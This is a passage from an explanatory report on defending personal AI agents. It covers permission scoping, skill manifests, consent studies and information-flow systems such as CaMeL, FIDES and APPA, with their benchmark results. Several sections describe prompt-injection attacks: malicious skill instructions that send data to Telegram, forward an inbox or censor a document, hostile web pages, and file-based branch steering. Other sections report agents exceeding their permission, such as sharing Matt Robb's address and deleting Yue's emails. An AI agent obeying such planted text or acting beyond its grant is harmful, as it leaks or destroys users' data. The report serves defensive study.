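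The two errors have different consequences. If the system denies a necessary permission, the agent can ask the user for it, so a rate of 21% might mean one interruption in every five tasks, which seems tolerable for occasional errands. Nobody is likely to notice an unnecessary permission until someone misuses it.

To estimate the security benefit, Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with an agent that holds every permission, this total fell by 27.9% when each agent held only the permissions its department might ever need, and by 84.4% when the small model was added. The measure also counts permissions that the system was wrong to remove, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system denied a necessary permission in 23% of tasks.

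The design also has rules against dangerous combinations of permissions that resemble the lethal trifecta. One rule removes an agent's web access if it can also read the database, except in the department that needs both. These rules had no effect while the small model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the model and applied the rules to everything a department was allowed to do, they blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent didn't need to use both permissions in the forbidden pair. A system could wait until the agent had used one and then block the other, but Noyan hasn't tested that.

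All 600 requests were legitimate, so the study provides little evidence about attacks. An attacker who can influence a task's description could get the model to grant too much access. With 100 test cases, the 21% could easily be off by eight points in either direction. The figures may also be too optimistic for personal agents, since a request like "sort out my Lisbon trip" makes it much less clear which permissions are needed than a detailed office request does.

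### Limiting what skills do

A skill's instructions may also lead an agent to do more than a request requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tracks a user's hours of concentrated work. If the user asks for a graph of the past seven days, the agent only has to read some local records. But the skill also includes instructions to collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history, and to send data to an outside Telegram account.

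Whether an action is excessive depends on the request, since another user might want to send a report to Telegram. Wu and colleagues therefore judge each sensitive action against the task. They count it as excessive if the request doesn't authorize it, or if the agent can complete the task without it. To test whether the agent needs the action, their system runs the skill again with the action removed. The system found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly 10%. A manual check of 300 of these findings suggests that about 94% are correct.

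They compared two remedies on 249 legitimate tasks. One deleted the excessive actions from the skills, while the other kept them but added a condition, such as sending the report only if the user has asked for it to be sent.

| | Action deleted | Action made conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 144 (57.8%) | 249 (100%) |
| Tasks with equivalent output | 130 (52.2%) | 236 (94.8%) |

Deletion did badly because an action that is excessive for one request is often the purpose of another. The perfect result for conditions probably overstates somewhat how well they work, because the system generated the tasks from the skills themselves and used generated tasks to write the conditions. Conditions may work less well for requests that the system didn't anticipate.

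The conditions also didn't stop 54 of the 472 excessive actions found in the original skills. They are largely written instructions in the skill's file, and Wu and colleagues report that the agent sometimes missed them among the other text. Yue's instruction to wait may have failed in a similar way.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the check outside the model. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it needs, much like the one an Android app declares. Before each tool call, a separate program compares the call with the manifest. If the manifest doesn't cover the call, the program blocks it or asks the user, who can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Allowing it for the session keeps the original limits, so approval to edit files in one folder applies only to that folder.

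Pan and colleagues tested this on three coding agents, using 50 skills, each in two malicious versions. In one version, the malicious instruction blended in with the skill's ordinary steps, and in the other it was obvious.

| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of blended-in attacks | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Success rate of obvious attacks | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 87.1% | 80.6% |

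The drop of 6.5 percentage points in task completion came entirely from OpenAI's Codex CLI, which completed 32 of 41 tasks with SkillGuard and 40 without it. Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code completed as many tasks with SkillGuard as without it. The researchers measured completion on skills that contained the blended-in attacks, so the drop could be larger or smaller in ordinary use. SkillGuard also increased the tokens the agents processed by about a quarter.

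No real users took part in the test, which automatically approved every request for a permission that the manifest declared. An attentive user might have stopped more attacks. But the researchers wrote the manifests by hand after studying the clean version of each skill, and a developer in a hurry would probably declare more permissions than necessary.

SkillGuard cut the number of successful attacks by about half, but some of the remaining ones show a general weakness of permissions. One malicious instruction told the agent to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address. Because the skill was meant to send email, its manifest already allowed everything the attack needed. Another instruction told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document it had permission to edit. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting which outside addresses a skill may contact, which would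 help with the first attack but not the second.

### More than one smallest set of permissions

Even a system that understood a task perfectly might not find a single smallest set of permissions for it. Suppose an agent has to read a user's calendar, and the provider offers only two permissions:

- A = {read calendar, change calendar}
- B = {read calendar, read email, read files}

Either set of permissions is enough for the task, but neither includes everything the other allows. A hijacked agent with A could delete her appointments but couldn't see her email, while one with B could read her email and files but couldn't change anything. Which is safer depends on whether she worries more about leaks or damage.

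Xu (2026) defines this formally in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. Let T be the set of operations that a task requires, and P the set that a grant of permissions allows. The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ P. It is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only a part of P. In the example, T contains only "read calendar", and A and B are both minimal. The provider could solve the problem by adding a permission that allows only reading the calendar, since it would be smaller than both.

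Real permission lists have gaps of this kind. An agent that needs to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can do so with either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The other allows 565, but only 61 of them change something, so an agent with this broader permission can do less damage.

Xu looked for such conflicts in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. About 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services, had more than one minimal grant. For Google, the figure was 3.2%, probably because it divides the permissions for each service more finely. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so the percentages don't show how often a personal agent would encounter the problem.

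Ranking permissions by risk doesn't always show which one to choose. Microsoft rates the risk of its permissions from 1 to 4. Two permissions that are each minimal for the same task both have a rating of 4, though one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can make requests) and the other reaches 11.

Models don't reliably choose the least risky grant either. Xu gave six leading models 1,708 choices between grants that were sufficient for the task and told them to pick the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of the choices, another option was no riskier on any of Xu's four measures and less risky on at least one. The measures were how many operations the grant allows, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative powers.

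Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Most users couldn't choose between two lists of several hundred operations, but they could probably answer a question such as "May the agent change your calendar, or would you rather let it read your email and files as well but change nothing?"

### What people agree to share

Asking the user works only if she can tell what a task requires. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study in which a simulated assistant asked people to share their data for tasks such as booking travel. For each request, they could choose options such as always sharing the data or never sharing it. The article doesn't give the number of participants.

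About 90% of participants shared unnecessary information with the assistant in at least some scenarios, often because it seemed harmless or they assumed the assistant needed it. About 95% chose to share something automatically at least once.

They also sometimes shared too little, withholding their social security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that needed them. The agent would then fail for lack of data, even though the user wanted the task done.

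Participants' willingness to share data depended heavily on the subject of the task. About 56% chose "share always" for entertainment, such as music and film recommendations, but only 22% did for finance. Within travel, they were willing to let the assistant check the weather but resisted when it tried to retrieve passport scans from their cloud storage. Separate settings for each type of data would fit these preferences better than one setting for the whole agent, but users would have to answer more questions.

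When the assistant asked for data irrelevant to the task, the share of participants who chose "share always" fell from about 83% to 74%. This suggests that many people notice some inappropriate requests, but most still granted automatic access. Participants were using a simulated assistant in a study, so they may have been more attentive than people trying to finish a real booking.

### Matt Robb's address

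Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to help him sell some items on Facebook Marketplace. He later said publicly that the agent had given someone his home address without permission, for a sale he had never agreed to. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that his posts went viral and that Singleton, the Meta executive, got involved. Robb then explained that he had given permission without realizing it.

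The agent had written a message template for the listing that included the pickup address. Robb expected it to check with him before sending the address to anyone. But he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so the agent sent the message to everyone who made an offer.

Muse's Sentinel, which checks outgoing requests, couldn't have prevented this if it treated Robb's choice as a standing policy. His mistake is easy to understand, because the two options differ in what he could review as well as in how often the agent asks. "Allow one time" would have let him check the buyer and the text before each message, but by choosing "allow always" he approved messages to buyers he hadn't met, about offers he hadn't seen. A narrower choice, such as "always answer questions about the item, but ask before sharing my address", would have avoided most of the interruptions and kept the address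 private.

Engadget also reports that Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, installed Muse's Mac app and found that the agent could read all of his text messages, although he believed he had explicitly refused access. Singleton replied that message syncing is off unless the user turns it on. Aten is certain that he never agreed, and nobody seems to have established what happened. He argues that even if he did click something by accident, a product shouldn't surprise people like this. He seems right, since users can't control access they don't know about.

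The operating system can make such choices harder by combining several kinds of data in one permission. On a Mac, for example, an app that reads the stored message history generally needs Full Disk Access, which also opens the user's mail, Safari data and backups. A user who wants an agent to find one text message can't use this permission to share only her messages. Cisco's cautious OpenClaw set-up left Full Disk Access off.

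An agent with narrow access can still be useful. Engadget's writer connected Muse to only two accounts outside Meta, the restaurant booking service OpenTable and the music service Spotify, because she considered them low-stakes. The agent set up price trackers for her, made a recipe book from videos she had saved on Instagram, and built a page to track her published articles. It did badly at making a playlist. None of these tasks required her email, bank account or files, though the recipe book used data Meta already held.

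### Approval fatigue

Asking the user about every action would have protected Robb's address, but people who see many requests stop reading them. The best available measurement comes from Anthropic, which reports that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 7% of requests were unwanted, a careful user would approve 93%, and so would someone who rejected 7% at random. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to include requests that people ought to refuse and count how many they approve. The permission study did something like this with its irrelevant data requests, and most participants still shared automatically. But it didn't measure approval fatigue, which would mean that people become less careful after, for example, a hundred requests.

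Individual approvals also take too long for a large job. If the user with the backlog needed five seconds to approve each of 3,000 emails, she would spend more than four hours approving them, most of it on newsletters she would never miss.

Software could answer some of the requests for her. In the permission study, researchers trained a model to predict people's decisions from their own past choices and those of similar users. Help Net Security reports that it was right about 85% of the time on more than 7,000 decisions, and more than 94% of the time when it answered only the cases in which it was confident. Even at 94%, the chance of getting ten independent decisions right is 0.94^10, or about 54%. A more basic problem is that the model learns what people choose rather than what a task requires. Since 90% of participants shared something unnecessary, a model that imitated them perfectly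 would too. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of Iterate.ai, adds that an attacker could plant text in a document to change what the system treats as necessary.

Grouping similar actions probably works better for email. The agent could sort the whole backlog without moving anything, then ask to archive 1,800 newsletters from 60 senders. The user could read the list of senders in a minute or two, remove the ones she cares about, and approve the rest at once. If she overlooked one, she could still find the messages in her archive. The agent could ask separately before sending a reply or deleting something, because mistakes there are harder to undo. These requests would be few enough that she might read them.

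Such a plan works only if the software enforces it. If the program running the tool calls for Yue's agent had blocked any deletion without a recorded approval, her emails would have been safe even if the agent lost her instruction to wait. A narrower token would also have helped. Google offers a scope that lets a program move Gmail messages to the trash but not delete them permanently, so a user who noticed the mistake within 30 days could recover them.

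## Controlling where private data can flow

A token can prevent an agent from sending email, but if it allows sending, it doesn't limit what the messages contain. Information-flow control (IFC) labels each piece of data by who may read it and how much to trust it. Before each action, a program outside the model checks the labels and applies fixed rules about where the data may go, so the agent can read private data without being free to send it anywhere. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of IFC in 1976.

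### Labels and how they combine

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t). R is the set of people who may read the data, and t is its trust level, which in the simplest case is either trusted or untrusted. If the agent combines data labelled (R, t) with data labelled (R′, t′), the result gets the label

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

When an agent combines data from two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the result, and the result gets the lower of the two trust levels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

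*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks that use such labels. Before the agent sends information, the system checks that every recipient is in R, the set of permitted readers. This limits what an attacker can steal, even after hijacking the agent. Before the agent takes an action with serious consequences, the system checks that the decision depended only on trusted data, which keeps an attacker's text from triggering the action.

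An IFC system can fairly easily trace which inputs affected which outputs in a conventional program. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, so IFC systems usually give each output the combined label of everything the model has read so far. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so that it carries only their labels.

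### Label creep on the business trip

Suppose the agent makes five tool calls for the Lisbon trip. It reads the calendar, looks up the bank balance, opens the hotel's web page, emails the hotel and sends the user a summary. The user doesn't mind if the hotel sees her travel dates, so the balance is the only sensitive item. The system treats the calendar and the bank as trusted sources, but not the web page.

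The table shows the label of everything the agent has read by the end of each call, for two orders of calls. The agent looks up the balance right after checking the calendar in the first order, and only after emailing the hotel in the second.

| Call | Balance before the email | Balance after the email |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | ({user, hotel}, trusted) | ({user, hotel}, trusted) |
| Bank balance | ({user}, trusted) | ({user}, untrusted) |
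| Hotel web page | ({user}, untrusted) | ({user, hotel}, untrusted) |
| Email to hotel | ({user}, untrusted) | ({user, hotel}, untrusted) |
| Summary to user | ({user}, untrusted) | ({user}, untrusted) |

In the first order, four of the five calls carry the sensitive label, which permits only the user to read the data. The system blocks the email because the hotel isn't in R, even though the message contains only an arrival time. (A strict system would also refuse to open the web page after the balance lookup, since a web request can carry data out. The example assumes an exception for the hotel's fixed address.)

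This is label creep, the spread of restrictive labels through an agent's work until harmless actions are blocked too. Reading more data can't reverse it, because intersecting the lists of permitted readers never adds a reader, and taking the minimum trust level never raises it. But changing the order of the calls can limit it. If the agent looks up the balance after emailing the hotel, only two of the five calls carry the sensitive label, and the email passes the reader check.

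The email still fails the trust check in both orders, because the agent has read the hotel's web page. A hostile page could contain instructions to write something else, and the system can't detect whether this one did. The agent could send the email before opening the page, but then it wouldn't have reception's closing time. To use the page and still send the email, a system has to keep the page's text away from the model that chooses the actions.

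### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from untrusted data. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the parts. For the hotel email, they would work like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads the calendar, opens the hotel's page, finds the closing time and sends one of two emails, depending on whether the user will arrive before or after closing.
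2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the closing time, the interpreter gives the page to a second model that has no tools. This quarantined model returns a value such as 22:00.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the policy for that tool.

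If the page contains an instruction to email out a passport scan, the planning model never receives it, and the quarantined model has no tool for sending anything. The instruction can only change the value the quarantined model returns. A false closing time could still cause the agent to send the wrong one of the two emails. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. Untrusted data can influence which planned steps the agent takes but can't add new ones.

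In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. They ran it with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, and repeated each task three times.

| | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
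| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 runs | 0 of 588 runs |

(The attack figures cover only the runs that finished.)

Separating the two models prevented nearly all the attacks before the system checked any labels. The policies prevented the rest but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. These estimates are rough because there were only 16 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends about 27 points either way. But another group found similarly low utility on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its policies on.

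The policies block some legitimate tasks, because many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the amount and recipient are in a file that an attacker could have edited. A policy that never lets such data determine a payment has to block this one even if nobody has tampered with the file.

In two of the five successful attacks, the separation itself failed. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and ran the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent again.

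CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program runs an assignment that depends on a secret. Suppose a program sets a variable named "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the second assignment, so "rich" stays true and unmarked. The program can then email an outsider only if "rich" is true, and the email reveals that the user has money. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made CaMeL treat it as trusted. These are faults in one implementation, but they suggest that label tracking is hard to get right.

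### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, keeps the ordinary agent loop but hides some of the data from the planning model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. For example, to forward three emails to the user on a chat service, the model needs to see that the emails exist but not what they contain.

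Other tasks depend on what the emails say. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if anyone has requested a meeting, the planning model needs to know whether anyone has. FIDES can query a quarantined model and limit the answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls the emails can then influence only one bit of what the planning model sees, which is too little to carry a new instruction. A second query extracts the date and time into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents.

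Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last column of the table shows the number of successful attacks after they removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The average weights the four task groups equally.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
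| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent halved its average utility. Hiding data recovered about eight points of that loss, but FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Much of the remaining loss came from the model rather than the rules, since GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to query the quarantined model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, hiding data reduced utility by only 6.3% when the label checks were off. Current models are much stronger than o1 and would probably lose even less.

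But a better model can't complete tasks that the policy forbids. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the workplace chat tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent has to read, and much of that data is untrusted. The same is true of only 5% of the office tasks, which suggests that how much the policy limits a personal agent depends a good deal on what its user asks for.

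FIDES doesn't try to prevent leaks through the agent's decisions. If the agent emails the hotel only when the balance is high enough, the hotel learns something about the balance just by receiving the email. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because a system that prevented them all could hardly let the agent do anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret.

### What AgentDojo can't show

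The zeros in the FIDES results are less impressive than they look. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but it also guarantees that the labels are correct. A real user's system would have to decide which data to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from.

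Many of AgentDojo's attacks are also easy to prevent by planning first. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never include. For example, a plan for summarizing recent payments has no step that sends money. A high score on these pairings is therefore little evidence of whether label checks work.

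Newer models already resist the benchmark's attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, through 160 of the office tasks without any defense, and no attack succeeded. They cite a 31% attack success rate for GPT-4o. Any defense tested on the newer model would therefore appear perfect, even if it did nothing.

AgentDojo's tasks are also short. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's plans average 4.9 tool calls on AgentDojo, while an adapted version's plans average 41.1 on desktop computer tasks. Label creep gets worse as a task goes on, and most AgentDojo tasks end after the agent has read something and acted on it once. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much label creep would hinder an agent on a long job.

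### APPA

APPA is a system that lets agents keep working after reading something untrusted or private, mainly by using temporary branches. Before opening the hotel's page, the agent starts a copy of itself with the same conversation and label. The copy reads the page, and only the copy's label drops to untrusted. The copy can return its answer to the original agent only in a form fixed in advance, such as a whole number for the hour when reception closes. The system then discards the copy. The original agent never reads the page's text, so it can still email the hotel.

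This works only if whoever set up the system treats the returned number as trusted. The fixed form keeps out hidden instructions, but a hostile page can still make the copy return the wrong hour. A branch could also check whether the balance covers the hotel and return yes or no. That answer would keep the balance's private label unless the set-up explicitly allows otherwise, because even a yes or no reveals something about the balance.

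APPA checks each call before it runs and again when its result comes back. The first check uses the label the call would produce as well as the agent's current label. Suppose a single tool reads a confidential document and emails it to an outside lawyer. If the agent has read nothing private before the call, a check of its current label alone would allow the email, and the system would detect the problem only after the email was sent.

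When APPA blocks a call, it lists the ways to proceed that the rules allow. The agent might complete a required step first, remove the sensitive details with an approved tool, use a branch, or ask an authority for an exception. The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. An exception covers only the exact call the authority saw, including its recipient and text, so it is much narrower than the "allow always" that exposed Robb's address.

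Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark with 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. In half of the runs, the agent's instructions encouraged it to follow commands it found in documents, which makes attacks more likely to succeed. The table shows their combined results for all three models and compares APPA with a version of the set-up that didn't enforce the rules.

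| Benchmark | Rules enforced | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-Corp | No | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| Bench-Corp | Yes | 89.2% | 0 of 600 runs |
| AgentThreatBench | No | 89.7% | 36.7% |
| AgentThreatBench | Yes | 70.8% | 0 of 720 runs |

With the rules on, utility ranged from 64.2% to 91% across individual models and instructions. For the unguarded versions on Bench-Corp, including one built on FIDES, Kravchenko and colleagues report utility of 90% to 92.5% and attack success rates of 30% to 39.5%.

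The rules lowered utility by less than two points on Bench-Corp but by about 19 on AgentThreatBench. Roughly 12 of those 19 points were lost because, on three tasks, APPA returned correct answers that lacked the exact phrase the scorer requires. The researchers also designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, so the loss may be larger on other work. The corresponding author's email address is at the software vendor Archestra, which may have a commercial interest in the results.

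The most useful result probably comes from the tests that removed parts of APPA. With Luna on Bench-Corp, the complete system finished 88% of the tasks. It finished 56.5% without branches and 35% when it couldn't carry out the listed remedies. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. The rules alone were enough to prevent the attacks in the test, and branches and remedies recovered most of the utility lost to blocked calls.

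No attack succeeded in the 1,320 guarded runs, but a low success rate is still possible. If each run had an independent chance p of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^1320. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.23%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. The bound applies only to attacks like those tested, and it is optimistic even for them because the runs repeat the same 44 task designs. If every repeat of a design always had the same outcome, there would be only 44 independent observations, and the bound would rise to about 6.6%.

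### How connections between agents spread labels

Another way to limit label creep is to divide the work among several agents, so that the one that looks up the balance isn't the one that writes to the hotel. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this. They measure the loss as

loss = (tool calls with the sensitive label) / (all tool calls).

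A call counts if it brings in sensitive data or if the agent making it already has the sensitive label. For the Lisbon trip, the loss is 4/5 if the balance lookup comes before the email and 2/5 if it comes after.

The simulation generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, with some calls depending on the results of others. It distributed the calls among five or more agents. An agent that received sensitive data was labeled sensitive from then on, even if it had only passed a message along. The researchers varied which agents could exchange messages directly.

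Systems with more direct connections lost less. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, arranging five agents around a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the loss, compared with connecting only the agents that needed each other's results. A ring added about three points, and connecting every agent to every other added none. The central arrangement loses the most because the coordinator relays everyone's messages, so it soon picks up the sensitive label and passes it on. Many real systems have such a coordinator, including a personal agent that assigns parts of a task to helpers.

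Direct connections between agents also become harder to monitor as their number grows. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, while 20 have 190. The loss also fell when Gregory and colleagues gave the sensitive tools to a few specific agents instead of spreading them at random. For a personal agent, this might mean one helper that handles only the bank account.

The simulation didn't use a language model, and its loss is only a proxy for utility. A call with the sensitive label isn't necessarily blocked. In the Lisbon example, the summary to the user carries the label in both orders, but the system permits it because the user may read her own balance. The simulation also had no way to relax a label, so it can't show how much of the loss a system like APPA would recover. But some loss remained even with ideal connections, which suggests that rearranging the agents won't be enough.

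### Who writes the labels

All these systems assume that someone has labelled the data correctly. A company may have lists of who can open each document, but nobody has labelled the contents of a typical inbox. Costa and colleagues inferred the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients. Under that rule, only the user and the airline may read the email about her new departure time, so the agent can't tell the hotel when she will arrive. The rule can also be too loose, for example when a friend emails several people about someone else's illness.

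Trust is no easier to label. Mail servers can often verify which domain sent an email, so a system could trust the airline's address. But the airline's emails might include text that an outsider wrote, so the system would also have to decide whether to trust the contents.

APPA lets people start with unlabelled tools. It marks data from those tools as unknown and lets the agent continue until a check depends on the missing label. An approved procedure then has to supply the label, or the call fails. This saves work at the start, but someone still has to write the procedure.

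*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defense for personal agents that labels sensitive records by where they came from and whom they belong to, so the agent doesn't have to judge what is sensitive. A separate program checks every message and shared document before it leaves. This helps against people who extract information without an obvious request, such as by asking the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. FlowSeal reduced the leak rate for that trick from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across all the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, slightly below the 75.9% for the best of the other defenses. The tests excluded prompt injection, so they don't show how well FlowSeal would work if the agent were hijacked.

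### Wrong but permitted values

Labels limit where data comes from and where it goes, but they don't show whether it is true. If the hotel's page gives a false closing time, the agent may send the user to a place that has already closed without breaking any rule. A malicious email could also make a quarantined model return an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver it as usual.

This problem accounts for the only two of 1,296 attacks that succeeded against Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues built in a programming language designed to track labels. They used a proof checker to verify the language's guarantee that secrets don't reach people who aren't allowed to read them. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request, so the agent followed the user's instruction with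 the wrong file. CaMeL's creators had reported the same kind of failure and considered it outside what their system was meant to prevent.

A system can reduce the damage by requiring trusted data for the arguments that matter most. For example, it could take the recipient of a payment only from the user's contacts, but allow the amount to come from the file. This would prevent the theft but not an inflated bill, and the agent couldn't pay anyone new.

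### When to relax a label

An agent that could never relax a label would be safe from many attacks but of little use for tasks such as paying bills. Randori's planning model can mark specific pieces of untrusted data as acceptable, but only before reading any of them. This ability raised the share of banking tasks Randori completed from 62.5% to 75% on Qwen3.7-plus and from 54.2% to 64.6% on MiMo-v2.5. It also made the two successful attacks possible, and nothing forces the planning model to use it sparingly. The guarantee for secrets still holds, because relaxing the trust level of data doesn't expand who is allowed to read it.

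FlowSeal also leaves part of the decision to a model. A separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and judges whether it reveals any of them. This model doesn't see the conversation, so an attacker can't argue with it there, but it could still miss a hint or a paraphrase.

The remaining option is to ask the user, which brings back approval fatigue. Labels could make the requests rarer and more informative, because the system would ask only when a rule blocks a call and could give the reason, as in "This email may contain your bank balance. Send it to the hotel?" But no real users answered such questions in the tests of CaMeL, FIDES and APPA, so it isn't known how often users would see them or how carefully they would read them.

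## Whether wider access is worth the risk

Even with the best of these controls, connecting an agent to someone's email carries some risk, and people disagree about whether to accept it. Some security experts advise keeping agents away from main accounts for now. Meta, Google and OpenAI offer agents that connect to those accounts. The companies rely on permissions, approvals and isolation to limit harm. Privacy advocates such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, object to the access itself, so better defenses against prompt injection would only partly answer their objection.

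### Keeping agents away from main accounts

Willison advises users to avoid the lethal trifecta entirely, because he doesn't expect vendors to protect them. Companies sell "guardrail" products that they say catch about 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. Researchers have proposed safer designs for developers who build an agent from scratch, but these don't help users who combine tools themselves. His advice would still permit an agent that reads a mailbox but has no way to send anything out, like the one Fowler describes.

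Several governments go further. On May 1, 2026, as CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their more specific recommendations include:

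- giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done
- having designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval
- requiring approval where a mistake would be costly, such as deleting critical records
- starting with small tasks and expanding access only as continued testing justifies it

They also suggest checking whether an organization could handle a repetitive task without an agent, or stop doing it. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

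The agencies wrote this for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a hijacked agent could do far more damage than one in a private inbox. But in August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals nearly the same advice, telling them to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid granting them broad access, and have a person review and approve what they do.

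The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on security, recommends that they keep agents off any device or network that holds highly sensitive information, because prompt injection is unsolved and may remain so. It says people with less to lose could try an agent whose maker follows good security practice and explains its defenses. This distinction seems sensible, since a leaked inbox could put a journalist's source in prison, while a leak of most people's email would do less harm.

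Some agent developers share their critics' caution. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) quotes OpenClaw's own documentation, which states that no "perfectly secure" setup exists. But if developers can only make prompt injection rarer, anyone who waits for a complete solution will never get the benefits of access.

### Connecting accounts and limiting the agent

People who connect their accounts argue that the access is what makes a personal agent worth having. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes connecting information across apps that otherwise work separately as the main strength of such agents. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, a reviewer says he was somewhat nervous about connecting his personal Gmail and expected little from it. Muse found an important message he had missed, drafted a reply, revised it with him and sent it. His employer's restrictions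 made it nearly impossible to connect his work account.

Chris Franco, an entrepreneur quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, had agents collect the receipts in his inbox into a spreadsheet. Within ten minutes, he found several subscriptions he wasn't using. He estimates that the job would have taken him hours, if he had ever done it. Franco accepts that the agents learn about sensitive family matters. He says people have given personal data to advertising platforms for 20 years and received only better-targeted ads, so he considers agents a much better deal. Such stories come from people who chose to try an agent, so they don't show what a typical user would gain.

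The companies say users can have these benefits and still control the agent. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says users can limit Muse to reading email and choose how long a permission lasts for many tasks, though they must approve every purchase. Muse also ignores password-reset links in a connected mailbox. OpenAI told users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", according to Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*. OpenAI also acknowledged that working directly with users' data creates new risks, and left users to decide what to share. Google's Gemini Spark also asks for approval before certain actions.

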